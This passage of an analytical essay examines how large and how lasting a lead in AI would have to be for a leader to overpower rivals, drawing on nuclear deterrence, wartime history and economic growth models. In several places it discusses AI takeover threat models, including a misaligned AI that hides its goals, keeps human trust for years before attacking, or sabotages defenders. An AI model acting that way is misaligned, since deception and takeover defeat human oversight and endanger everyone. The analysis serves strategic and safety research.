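Technology and surprise look more important in Peru. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and fewer than 200 men captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in the middle of his own army. But Atahualpa had just won a civil war, and Pizarro later gained allies among the people Atahualpa had defeated. The Mapuche, farther south, had time to adapt. They learned to fight on horseback and kept most of their land free of Spanish rule until Spain lost Chile.

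Kokotajlo replied that an AI could have allies too, and that a takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI secretly advising one of them. His reply helps show that a small force can conquer a large one, but the Spanish conquests still don't tell us how large a technological lead would be enough without allies and smallpox. Smallpox is a better analogy for an attack that the victim has no defence against. One participant in the group compared its victims to computer networks that can withstand ordinary hackers but not attacks an AI designs for them. A rival with near-peer AI could at least use it to look for its own weaknesses.

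Aschenbrenner's main example in *Situational Awareness* (2024) is the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq had one of the largest armies in the world, but the ground war lasted 100 hours. Aschenbrenner says the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the lopsided outcome to a technological lead of a few decades in guided weapons, sensors, stealth and tank sights, and argues that superintelligence could give its owner at least as great an advantage.

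The political scientist Stephen Biddle had offered a different explanation in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996). He pointed out that some coalition units with much older equipment, such as American marines in older-generation tanks, still suffered very few losses. He also studied a battle in which American cavalry destroyed part of Iraq's Republican Guard. The Iraqis had failed to post sentries far enough forward, and had put their vehicles behind piles of loose sand that revealed their positions but couldn't stop a shell. Simulations of the battle suggested that American losses would have been far higher if the Iraqis had avoided such mistakes, or if the Americans had lacked their advanced technology.

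Biddle concluded that technology mattered mainly because it let a skilled army exploit an unskilled army's mistakes. Against an opponent that made few mistakes, the same weapons would have produced a much less one-sided war. If he was right, Aschenbrenner can't attribute the one-sided result to a few decades' lead in technology alone.

However, an AI that can plan operations, train officers and check every unit's position provides skill as well as technology, so a large enough lead in AI could produce both of Biddle's causes. But a near-peer system would also help the rival, because even a somewhat weaker AI could catch basic mistakes such as failing to post sentries.

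In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander writes that if the United States has nuclear weapons and is willing to use them, and Russia has none, the United States "automatically wins every conflict". He thinks true superintelligence would be decisive in the same sense.

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, but it didn't automatically get its way. Stalin tightened his control over eastern Europe, and in 1948 he blockaded the western sectors of Berlin. The Americans supplied the city by air rather than threatening to destroy Moscow if he didn't back down.

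Part of the explanation is that the United States had few bombs, about nine in the middle of 1946 and about fifty in the middle of 1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The committee didn't expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe.

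American leaders also had political and moral reasons to hold back. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that these leaders didn't think the public would tolerate a preemptive nuclear attack, and didn't want to start another war or look like the aggressor. Alexander's claim assumes a country is willing to use its weapons, so this reluctance doesn't contradict it. The Harmon committee's findings are harder for him to answer, because a monopoly on fifty bombs probably wasn't decisive, though a monopoly on thousands might well have been.

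Alexander suggests that superintelligence might be easier to use than the bomb, since it might change a regime without bloodshed. That would remove the main moral objection, but some of today's rivals can retaliate with nuclear weapons, which no rival of the United States could do in 1948.

### What it takes to overpower a nuclear state

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. A leader could defeat a nuclear rival's conventional army and still lose its own largest cities to nuclear retaliation within an hour. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Govind Pimpale therefore defines decisive strategic advantage as the ability to incapacitate all other states' nuclear arsenals at the same time without receiving unacceptable damage in return. To overpower one nuclear rival, the leader has to incapacitate only that rival's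 arsenal without receiving such damage, but other nuclear powers have to stay out of the war.

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, wrote about AI and deterrence for *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and discussed it at length in the 80,000 Hours interview. Lalwani described three ways to defeat a second strike. The attacker could destroy the weapons before anyone launches them, disable the systems through which leaders give the order, or shoot the missiles down. The combined effect of these measures can be written as

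R₂ = N × s × c × d

where R₂ is the number of warheads that arrive in retaliation, N is how many the rival had, s is the share that survives the attack, c is the share of survivors whose crews can still launch, and d is the share of launched warheads that get through the defences. Suppose the rival has 300. The attacker destroys 90 percent of them, prevents half of the remainder from launching and shoots down half of those that do launch. Then 300 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 7.5, so seven or eight warheads would still arrive on average.

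Reducing that number to nearly zero is difficult because the attacker needs to succeed almost everywhere. If the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 200 targets, independently of the others, two survive on average, and the chance that none do is only about 13 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.95 percent chance of destroying each one. If failures share a cause, such as a wrong assumption in the AI's model of the rival's forces, the attack might succeed completely or fail at many targets at once.

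How much damage is unacceptable isn't a technical question, and Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought on it. The dominant view among academics is that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's nuclear weapons would mean little, because the remaining 10 percent could still devastate the United States. The other view, long the policy of the American government, is that limiting the damage is worthwhile even if the attacker can't prevent it entirely. Its supporters see a real difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, and they think a country that could keep its losses to two could make more credible threats.

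According to *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, the most extreme version of the first view is that even a vulnerable arsenal has a large deterrent effect. An attacker who is fairly sure of destroying the whole arsenal still has to consider what happens if it is wrong.

### Whether AI could find and destroy the weapons

Some scholars thought second-strike capability was eroding well before the current race for advanced AI. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that technological advances are making it harder for countries to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's military forces, here its nuclear weapons, rather than its cities.

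Lieber and Press give some of their evidence in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a policy brief based on their article. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo. By the time they wrote, better guidance had raised this to about 90 percent. They conclude that a plausible strike could destroy even a large arsenal, such as one with 200 hardened silos.

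Moving and hidden weapons are harder targets. In the 1991 Gulf War, which Aschenbrenner uses to show the power of a technological lead, the coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles, even though it was winning almost everything else. Lieber and Press think this task has become easier because sensors are better and more numerous, and computers process their data much faster. They still expect the strongest countries to keep secure forces, while weaker countries with smaller arsenals struggle to do so. The leader's advantage would therefore depend on which nuclear state it faced.

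Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, object that Lieber and Press give no "technically valid basis" for thinking that American missile submarines are becoming vulnerable. This is a strong objection to any claim that every nuclear force is at risk, but it doesn't settle whether a side with an AI lead could disarm a country with fewer or noisier submarines.

Advanced AI could help an attacker by combining weak signals from many sensors, or by sorting satellite images faster than human analysts can. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a large AI lead could upset the deterrence that has limited great-power war since the late 1950s. In his earlier essay, he expected AI-assisted research to help a country design and deploy the necessary weapons, so the lead would have to last long enough for the country to build them.

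Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that this would be enough. They think submarines are the hardest case. The oceans cover tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks most radar signals, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another. Better software can't find a signal that no sensor has picked up, and covering the oceans with sensors would mean placing many of them in waters that the rival patrols. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

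Lieber and Press report that the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea during some periods of the Cold War. Winter-Levy agrees that American tracking was better than people commonly acknowledge, particularly from the 1960s to the 1980s, when Soviet submarines were noisier and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea. But he denies that this tracking ever gave the United States the ability to disarm the Soviet Union, because it would also have had to destroy the Soviet missiles on land at the same time.

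Even a richer leader can lose a spending competition over missile defence, because an attacker's decoys are often much cheaper than a defender's interceptors. Winter-Levy mentions a proposed American system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years. It might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but it would have to learn from data that the rival has good reason to falsify.

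The two researchers are least certain about cyberattacks. Nuclear command systems may already have weaknesses that an advanced AI could exploit. However, governments protect these systems heavily and keep several independent versions, and an attacker can't rehearse against the real ones without revealing the plan. Even disabling them might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system to launch a response if its leaders were dead.

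Many of the countermeasures don't require advanced AI. A country can hide its mobile launchers under netting, drive them faster or build decoys. A rival might therefore be able to protect its weapons even if it is much further behind than a near-peer. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI could also improve deception by helping a country design decoys and false signals that offset the attacker's better sensors. But a RAND paper he co-wrote earlier suggested, according to Army Technology's summary, that advances in sensors could let a country destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missiles, making a first strike safer for the attacker and possibly more likely.

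These two arguments are compatible, since AI can help both the side that searches and the side that hides. If hiding is much easier than searching, the difference between their AIs matters less. Geist also argues that some of the problems involved in searching may be too hard to compute, even for an extremely advanced AI. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far.

Other recent work leaves the question open. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether AGI will fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly make destructive capabilities available to more people. If it mainly spreads those capabilities, a leader would have more opponents who could hurt it. RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends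 that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster and countering its adversaries' AI-enabled forces, whether or not it wins the race. That advice assumes that a country can defend itself without having the best AI.

### A plan that nobody can test

Lalwani asks whether the leading state's president would believe an AI that reported it had located all the rival's weapons. The AI would have to be certain that it had seen through every decoy, and nobody could test the plan in advance. If the president believed the AI and it was wrong, millions would die.

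Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that the risks countries take with AI in nuclear matters will depend on their beliefs about the technology as well as on its actual progress. He describes "trust gaps", periods in which people's confidence lags behind what the technology can do. During a trust gap, a leader might be able to disarm a rival but not dare to try. Overconfidence would be more dangerous, because a president who trusted an AI too much might order an attack that fails.

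A very fast intelligence explosion would weaken several of these objections. Winter-Levy thinks the danger depends on whether the leader can turn AI progress into a military advantage faster than its rival can adapt. The rival would notice a fleet of new sensors or a huge missile defence system, but it might not notice that the leader had become much better at interpreting data from existing sensors, and so wouldn't know that it needed more decoys. He still expects testing, military planning and political doubts to slow the leader down, though he admits that nobody knows by how much.

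The leader might instead try to dominate a rival without attacking its nuclear weapons, for example by controlling its economy or disrupting its society through cyberattacks and propaganda. Winter-Levy accepts that new technologies could make this possible but thinks past cases give little reason to expect it. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times the economic power of North Korea. Neither advantage has been enough to force the nuclear-armed opponent to give up something it cares about deeply.

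Nuclear theorists such as Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis argued that once both sides can retaliate, disputes depend less on who is stronger and more on who is willing to run a greater risk of nuclear war. A government fighting for its survival will probably take more risks than one trying to expand its influence. A better AI might help the leading state judge how far it can push its rival, but it wouldn't make that state's citizens any less vulnerable to retaliation.

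Nuclear deterrence can't prevent every loss of power. Whoever leads in AI might take over a rival's export markets or win away its allies, and the rival might decide that no single loss was worth a nuclear war. It could then become much weaker over several years without ever having a good moment to retaliate. If its government foresaw this, it might threaten to use nuclear weapons earlier, but that threat would be harder to believe while the country was still safe.

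### The lead needed against different states

An attacker would need the smallest lead against a state that has neither advanced AI nor nuclear weapons. If the Gulf War is any guide, an attacker with more skilled forces and military technology a few decades ahead could destroy the state's army with very few losses. Kokotajlo's premise about thirty-year leads also implies that such a lead would be enough, though Biddle's evidence suggests that a well-trained army could inflict heavy losses before being defeated. Governing the country afterwards might take a much larger lead, or a very large number of machines. The main uncertainty is whether another power would lend the country its AI or fight on its side.

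A near-peer without nuclear weapons is much harder to overpower, and the size of its forces matters a great deal. Suppose it has as many units as the leader, and fighting on its own territory makes each one three times as effective. By Lanchester's square law, the leader would need more than three times the quality to win. If an equally strong ally joined the defence, the leader would face twice as many units and need more than twelve times the quality.

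If fighting quality rose in proportion to AI capability, and capability doubled every four months, these ratios would be equivalent to leads of about six and fourteen months. If capability doubled every month, the leads would be about seven weeks and three and a half months. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates, because the law is unreliable and better software takes time to improve an army. But they show why a lead that could defeat one country might be too small to defeat two. The defender might also have a nuclear-armed ally, although the leader could doubt that the ally would risk its own cities to protect another country's.

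A single ratio is a poor measure of the lead needed against a nuclear-armed near-peer, because an AI could be a thousand times better at designing factories and still miss one submarine. The leader needs an advantage specifically in finding, disabling and intercepting weapons, large enough to overcome a rival whose own AI is helping to hide them. If even a few surviving warheads are unacceptable, a lead of several months looks insufficient at anything like the current pace of progress. An extreme intelligence explosion might produce a large enough gap, since it could lead to inventions that nobody can now foresee, but even that might not be enough if hiding weapons still takes far fewer resources than searching for them.

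## How long a lead must last

An AI might design a sensor that could find every missile submarine, but the submarines would stay hidden until somebody had built the sensors and put them in the sea, and the time needed to do so is part of the conversion time.

Suppose a leader is six months ahead when AI progress levels off, so its rival will have equally good AI six months later. If the leader can build decisive forces in three months, the rival's AI will catch up too late, three months after those forces are ready. If building them takes two years, the rival will have equally good AI for the last eighteen months, which it can use to design countermeasures and build its own forces.

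The leader may still have a larger industrial base after a rival catches up in AI, and how much larger depends on how fast factories multiply. Suppose each side's factories and robots start to double every year once the best AI is running them. If the leader's start six months earlier, it has about 1.4 times as many as an otherwise equal rival for as long as the doubling continues. If they double every month instead, it has 64 times as many.

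Nobody knows how long conversion would take with very advanced AI. *Decisive Economic Advantage* gives a range of 2.5 to 6.5 years for building a semiconductor factory today, and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. Kokotajlo has described how a company's AIs might build microscopic robots, or something similar, in under three months. They would first improve themselves until they were much better than human scientists, and work out how to build the machines. They would then run only the experiments they needed, perhaps in thousands of laboratories at once, and build them. He put the chance that this could work between 5 and 50 percent, and Davidson agreed that it was above 5 percent.

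### Six months behind, or three

Kokotajlo and Davidson had already disagreed about timing in July 2025, when they discussed Buterin's critique of *AI 2027*. They were considering whether a company with a loyal AI could protect people from a stronger, misaligned one. Kokotajlo thought the defenders would probably be too far behind if they trailed by six months. He said he would feel more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, even during an intelligence explosion. Davidson answered that an AI takeover and building physical infrastructure would both take years, so a six-month delay "seems fine".

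Kokotajlo's worry makes most sense if decisive action takes about three months, and Davidson's reply makes most sense if it takes two years. They could therefore disagree about who would win even if they agreed about how good each AI was.

Davidson's reply is stronger for attacks that require a lot of construction, such as building a robot army, because defenders would have time to notice and respond. But Kokotajlo feared that the stronger AI would think of a strategy the defenders had missed, or would sabotage their countermeasures, and neither might require a new factory. A defender six months behind might have years to prepare for drones but only a few hours to deal with an unfamiliar attack on its computers.

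*AI 2027* itself gives Davidson some support, because Agent-5 waits about two and a half years after it could first attempt a coup. If there had been a loyal AI six months behind, it would have had about two years to work against Agent-5.

Davidson saw his view as a reason to oppose merging all the AI companies into one project. He thought it should also make us less worried about a world in which only one company learns to make its AI safe. But it implies, too, that a foreign government with a loyal AI could be six months behind and still resist someone who wants to dominate the world.

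### Outgrowing everyone else

A month later, in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson examined a slower route to power that involves no attack. He asked whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage just by growing faster than everybody else. He deliberately left out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop it.

Ordinary economic growth doesn't change the relative sizes of countries' economies if they all grow at the same rate. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and would remain so if both doubled every thirty years. Davidson thinks AGI could change this because a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output to spend. Its economy would then grow faster as it got bigger. He notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very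 much.

He represents this kind of growth with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the time since then and k is a constant, the same for every country. The growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

Suppose each country's growth rate rises in proportion to its output. Country A starts with an output of 60 and a growth rate of 3 percent a year, while Country B starts with an output of 40 and a growth rate of 2 percent. After 30 years A's output is 600 and B's is 100. After 33 years A's is 6,000 and B's is about 118, so A's share of the total has risen from 60 percent to 98 percent.

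As with AI capability, the ratio between the leader and its rival grows, but the number of years between them does not. In Davidson's example, the leader's economy is 50 percent larger than its rival's, which puts it about 14 years ahead when growth is 3 percent a year. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large as its rival's.

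### Four objections to outgrowing the world

Because countries trade, a country's growth also depends on what its trading partners produce. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If all the other countries traded with one another, they would form a bloc with three times the US output, and by Davidson's equation the bloc would grow faster. He concludes that a country needs more than 50 percent of world output to outgrow all the others.

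Davidson thinks a lead in AI could plausibly take the United States past 50 percent of world output. He points out that Britain's share rose eightfold with the Industrial Revolution. The rest of the world now produces three dollars for each American dollar, so an eightfold rise would make the ratio 8 to 3 and give the United States about 70 percent. The same rise would give China about two-thirds.

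Britain is a weak precedent. By Davidson's figures, its share of world output took four centuries to grow from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. An alliance would have less far to go. Davidson's rough figures put the combined share of the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia at 50.5 percent, though the group would lose its majority if Australia left.

No country can make everything it needs. The most advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could replace them. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. If the United States produced more than half of world output before the cut, it still would afterward, so it could still outgrow the others. It would soon make up the loss if its output later doubled every year,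 or even every week. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to negotiate better terms.

This answer depends on both sides losing the same share of their output. If a country with 60 percent of world output broke off trade and lost two-thirds of its output, while the rest of the world lost only half, each side would be left with 20 percent of the original world total, and the country would no longer have a majority.

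Davidson is more worried about diffusion. Followers can copy technology that a leader has to discover, which is partly how Japan and China grew so much faster than the United States in the twentieth century. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce simply by announcing it with a graph of how its performance improved as it used more computing power. Foreign companies can also train models on the outputs of an AI they rent, or take apart a robot they have bought.

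To prevent this, a government would have to ban many profitable sales. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a great deal by selling their AIs' labour abroad. In Davidson's example, American AIs show German workers how to build robots with German machines, and those robots then build more robots in Germany. The United States would earn money, but much of the new industry would be in other countries.

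Banning such sales would give the United States a larger share of world output in the long run but make it poorer in the short run. Many Americans would object, especially if the ban harmed other democracies. Davidson thinks a small group that had taken power in a coup might impose the ban anyway. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their existing chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

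His last objection is that outgrowing others sets a dangerous precedent. As with Bostrom's conspirators, a majority that had outgrown everyone else might split, and its larger part could then outgrow the rest. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and that a single country's government could stop half of its economy from breaking away. One commenter doubted that a government could do this, because one whose population had become relatively poor might be too weak to restrain the people who owned the AI.

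After considering these objections, Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a "concerted and well-coordinated effort" to stop its technology from spreading. He doesn't know how hard that would be, or whether any country would try.

Even then the lead might not last, because a leader that had reached the limits of technology would stop growing and other countries could catch up. Davidson suggests that it could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space first. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would have far more energy than countries that stayed on Earth. If countries claimed space in proportion to their output, a leader with 90 percent of world output would keep its 90 percent share permanently. Its share would rise only if arriving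 first let it claim more than that, which Davidson thinks is plausible but uncertain.

### How fast factories would have to multiply

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. He supposes it has a monopoly on the best AI and owns $1 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and robots. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the monopoly lasts another nine months, the company's capital has to double every month to overtake the rest of the world, since nine doublings would turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion.

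The same arithmetic works for any leader:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(capital of the rest ÷ capital of the leader)

The company needs about 8.6 doublings to match the rest of the world's capital. A country that already had a quarter of the world's capital would need only about 1.6.

| Doubling time | Company starting with $1 trillion | Country starting with a quarter of the world's capital |
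|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8.6 years | 19 months |
| 6 months | 4.3 years | 9.5 months |
| 3 months | 2.2 years | 4.8 months |
| 1 month | 8.6 months | 7 weeks |

These times are too short if the rest of the world's capital also grows, but they may be too long if much existing capital, such as shops and offices, is of little use in an economy run by AI and robots.

Davidson estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AGI, in which case the company would need to keep its monopoly for almost nine years. A commenter asked why he had measured the speed at that point rather than later in the intelligence explosion, when better AI could design faster ways to build things. Davidson accepted the point and raised his estimate of the company's chances, but he would still bet against it. In one of his more favourable cases, the company has a six-month lead and $250 billion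 of capital, which doubles every month. Six doublings would bring that to only $16 trillion, so the doubling time would have to keep getting much shorter.

A country could use a six-month lead more easily. By the formula, a country with a quarter of the world's capital would match the rest of the world combined in six months if its capital doubled every 3.8 months. Kokotajlo argued in the comments that something like this would happen, because industry would start growing rapidly while AI was still improving rapidly. By the time a rival had made up the six months, the leader would have more than half of the world's output, at least of the kinds most useful for further growth, and could stop trading with everyone else.

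Davidson agreed that this would be enough. But he thought it was hard to know whether physical capital would be doubling in less than three months so soon after the burst of software progress. If that burst ended with many years of industrial growth still to come, Germany, for example, would get equally good AI and might have time to catch up.

The length of a lead also affects how well the leader can bargain. Davidson pointed out that if the fictional company OpenBrain needed ASML's help, ASML could demand a large share of the profits. If OpenBrain refused, ASML could wait six months and work with the next company that built equally good AI. Kokotajlo thought OpenBrain could steal ASML's data, bribe its employees, try to buy the company or pay its suppliers to help build replacement machines. Davidson replied that ASML keeps its secrets in its employees' heads and on offline computers, and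 that replacing its machines would take many months.

But ASML can wait only if somebody else is going to catch up. Kokotajlo expected a leader with superintelligence to look for ways to delay its rivals, such as sabotage or political manoeuvres. Davidson thought this was Kokotajlo's strongest argument, because a leader that could hold everyone else back for years would have time for a much slower conversion.

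### RAND's model of two blocs

Davidson's equation contains no force that would close a gap. Tobias Sytsma's model, in the peer-reviewed *Decisive Economic Advantage* (RAND, February 2026), has two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, with some forces that widen the gap between them and others that close it. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if the growth its lead produces widens the gap faster than copying and investment can close it, so that the follower can no longer restore the balance through its own policies.

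The model follows gaps in the quality of the blocs' technology (Δx), in how widely they use AI (Δz) and in their hardware (Δh). The gaps are logarithmic, as in Sytsma's formula for income, and three equations give the speed at which they change:

dΔx/dt = φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

dΔz/dt = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

dΔh/dt = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

The symbols have these meanings:

- φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's temporary head start in technology, use of AI and hardware.
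- λx, λz and λh give each gap's effect on itself. A negative value makes the gap shrink, for example because the follower copies the leader, and a positive value makes it grow.
- β is how much a bloc improves its technology by using AI, and ρ is how much better technology helps it to use more AI.
- τ is how strongly a shortage of hardware holds back the use of AI.
- μ is how much of an advantage in income (Δy) goes into an advantage in hardware.

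The gap can grow without limit in several ways. If λx is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI, as in an intelligence explosion. If λx is negative but hardware is plentiful, the leader can still pull away by learning from its wider use of AI, provided βρ is greater than λxλz. If hardware is scarce, the leader can instead spend its extra income on more hardware, which lets it use more AI and earn still more.

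In one of Sytsma's examples, λx and λz are both −0.2, so the gaps would shrink fairly quickly on their own, but β and ρ are both 0.9. The gaps grow because βρ is 0.81, while λxλz is 0.04. In another example, λx and λz are both −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The follower catches up because βρ is 0.005, while λxλz is 0.0625.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and assumed that investment responded either quickly or slowly to differences in productivity. He ran 500 simulations of each of the eight combinations.

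The head start is the period during which φ, ξ and ψ have their full values, after which they fade, so it is not quite the same as a clock-time lead. If φ is 1, the highest value he used, a three-month head start by itself makes the leader's technology about 1.3 times as good as the follower's, while a 24-month head start makes it about 7 times as good. Because a longer head start also creates a larger gap, the simulations can't show the effect of duration alone.

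Sytsma measured extreme dominance by counting the simulations in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If their incomes started equal, the leader's would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year to reach that ratio. Lowering the threshold to 50 times would have raised the count only slightly.

| Head start | Investment | Gap closes | Gap grows, but stays below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
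|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

Lengthening the head start from three months to 24 made the 100-fold gap more common, but hardly changed how often the follower caught up. In this model, whether a gap closes or grows depends on the feedbacks, and the head start mainly affects how large it becomes. Depending on the feedbacks, three months can be enough or 24 months too short. A growing gap may also stay small for a long time. In the simulations where it grew without reaching 100-fold, the leader was only about 30 percent richer on average after 20 years.

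These percentages depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew his parameters, so they are not probabilities of real events. He let λx take any value from −0.30 to 0.50 with equal likelihood, so about 62 percent of the draws were positive. In his model a positive λx is enough to make the gap grow, so his choice of range ensured that it would grow in most simulations. If the range had stopped at 0.10, only a quarter of the draws would have been positive.

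Sytsma based the range for λz partly on the spread of smartphones, and the ranges for hardware on the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres. For the upper limit of λx, he assumed that AI makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for technology in general, and that a quarter of the leader's gain survives copying. There was no historical evidence for β and ρ, so he used the full range from 0 to 1. He presents the results as patterns that appear across many assumptions, not as forecasts.

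The choice of λx also explains most of the 100-fold gaps. λx was positive in 1,942 of the 2,024 simulations that reached a gap that large. Reinvestment in hardware was the main cause in 80 of the other 82, and learning from the use of AI was the main cause in 2. In this model, extreme economic dominance is possible without an intelligence explosion, but rare.

The 100-fold gap usually takes much longer to appear than the head start lasts. Sytsma's summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* gives a median of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one, although the fastest cases took about three years. The follower has time to respond in most cases, so Sytsma also tested two policies it might adopt once the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to expand its hardware. "Ecosystem containment"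 uses measures such as technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other markets.

| Policy | 100-fold gap avoided, with an intelligence explosion | 100-fold gap avoided, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial fails against an intelligence explosion partly because of how Sytsma models denial. Even the strong version lowers λx by only 0.06, for example from 0.3 to 0.24, so the gap continues to reinforce itself. Denial's high success rate without an explosion comes from only about eighty simulations. That rate also depends on the assumption that a follower with a fifth of the leader's income can still cut off things the leader needs, which would be easier for a bloc that included ASML than for one that didn't.

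Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. With an intelligence explosion, strong denial prevented a 100-fold gap about 25 percent of the time if the follower started early enough, roughly twice as often as when the follower waited until the gap was fivefold. Without an explosion, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, so waiting mostly hurt followers with weaker policies.

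### Whether economic dominance is control

A leader that is 100 times richer than a rival doesn't automatically control it. Sytsma says that a decisive economic advantage is "not a claim about coercive dominance", and his model contains no armies, alliances or nuclear weapons. It also assumes that AI stays obedient.

A leader might turn wealth into control over a country that couldn't defend itself. In the discussion of Davidson's essay, Kokotajlo compared foreign-owned robot factories to the mines, plantations and railways that Europeans built in Africa, America and India, often by peaceful trade. Davidson admitted that the comparison with colonialism was "chilling", but replied that the German government could tax American companies' factories in Germany, so Germany would keep part of the wealth. However, a government can tax foreign companies only while it is strong enough to enforce its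 laws.

After reading the essay, Winter-Levy pointed out to Davidson that a rival is in a stronger position if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this, but replied that a country with such a large economic lead would also gain a large technological lead, which would probably let it remove the rival's ability to retaliate "at some point". The leader would then have to stay ahead long enough to turn AI into wealth, and wealth into weapons that could disarm its rival.

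The rival might not become weaker in the meantime. In the example of hyperbolic growth, Country B's share of output falls from 40 percent to 2 percent, but its output nearly triples. It could afford more submarines and missiles than it had at the start, though Country A could spend far more on searching for them.

One commenter thought that fifty years after the burst of progress in software, the leader could have made nuclear retaliation irrelevant by moving much of its industry and population into space. But anyone still living in the leader's cities on Earth would be in danger, and the rival would also have had decades to build in space. Kokotajlo, who is much more confident than Davidson that a short lead would be enough, also thinks that growth alone wouldn't secure the lead. He wrote that the leader would at some point have to use its wealth to conquer territory or claim space, or the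 rest of the world would eventually catch up.

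## What rivals can do while they are behind

If a leader needs years to turn its AI into wealth and weapons, its rivals have that long to interfere. The misaligned AI in a takeover scenario usually avoids interference by hiding what it wants. Agent-5 in *AI 2027*, for example, keeps people's trust for more than two years before it attacks. A government that builds the same system for itself can't count on such trust abroad, and foreign governments can watch its data centres being built.

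Rivals also have to act in time. Suppose a lead will become decisive 18 months after the leader starts a project. A rival notices after six months and takes another three to decide what to do. It then has nine months left, so a response that takes a year to work would come too late.

Katzke and Futerman think a project to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be very hard to hide, because it would need enormous data centres. A rival could also monitor electricity use, supply chains and what researchers were doing. A slow-growing lead is especially easy to notice early. Katzke and Futerman expect rivals to interfere with such a project well before it produces a decisive advantage.

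However, a satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show how capable the AI inside it is. A company could use the same building to answer customers' questions or to automate its own research. As Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI the way they count planes and missiles, and assessments of what it can do are often wrong. A rival that underestimates the leader will act too late, and one that overestimates it may start an unnecessary war. Very fast progress is a problem even for a rival with good spies. If an intelligence explosion made the lead decisive after eight months instead of 18, the rival in the example would still be debating what to do.

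### What each response requires

| Response | What the rival must know | When it must act | How the leader might answer |
|---|---|---|---|
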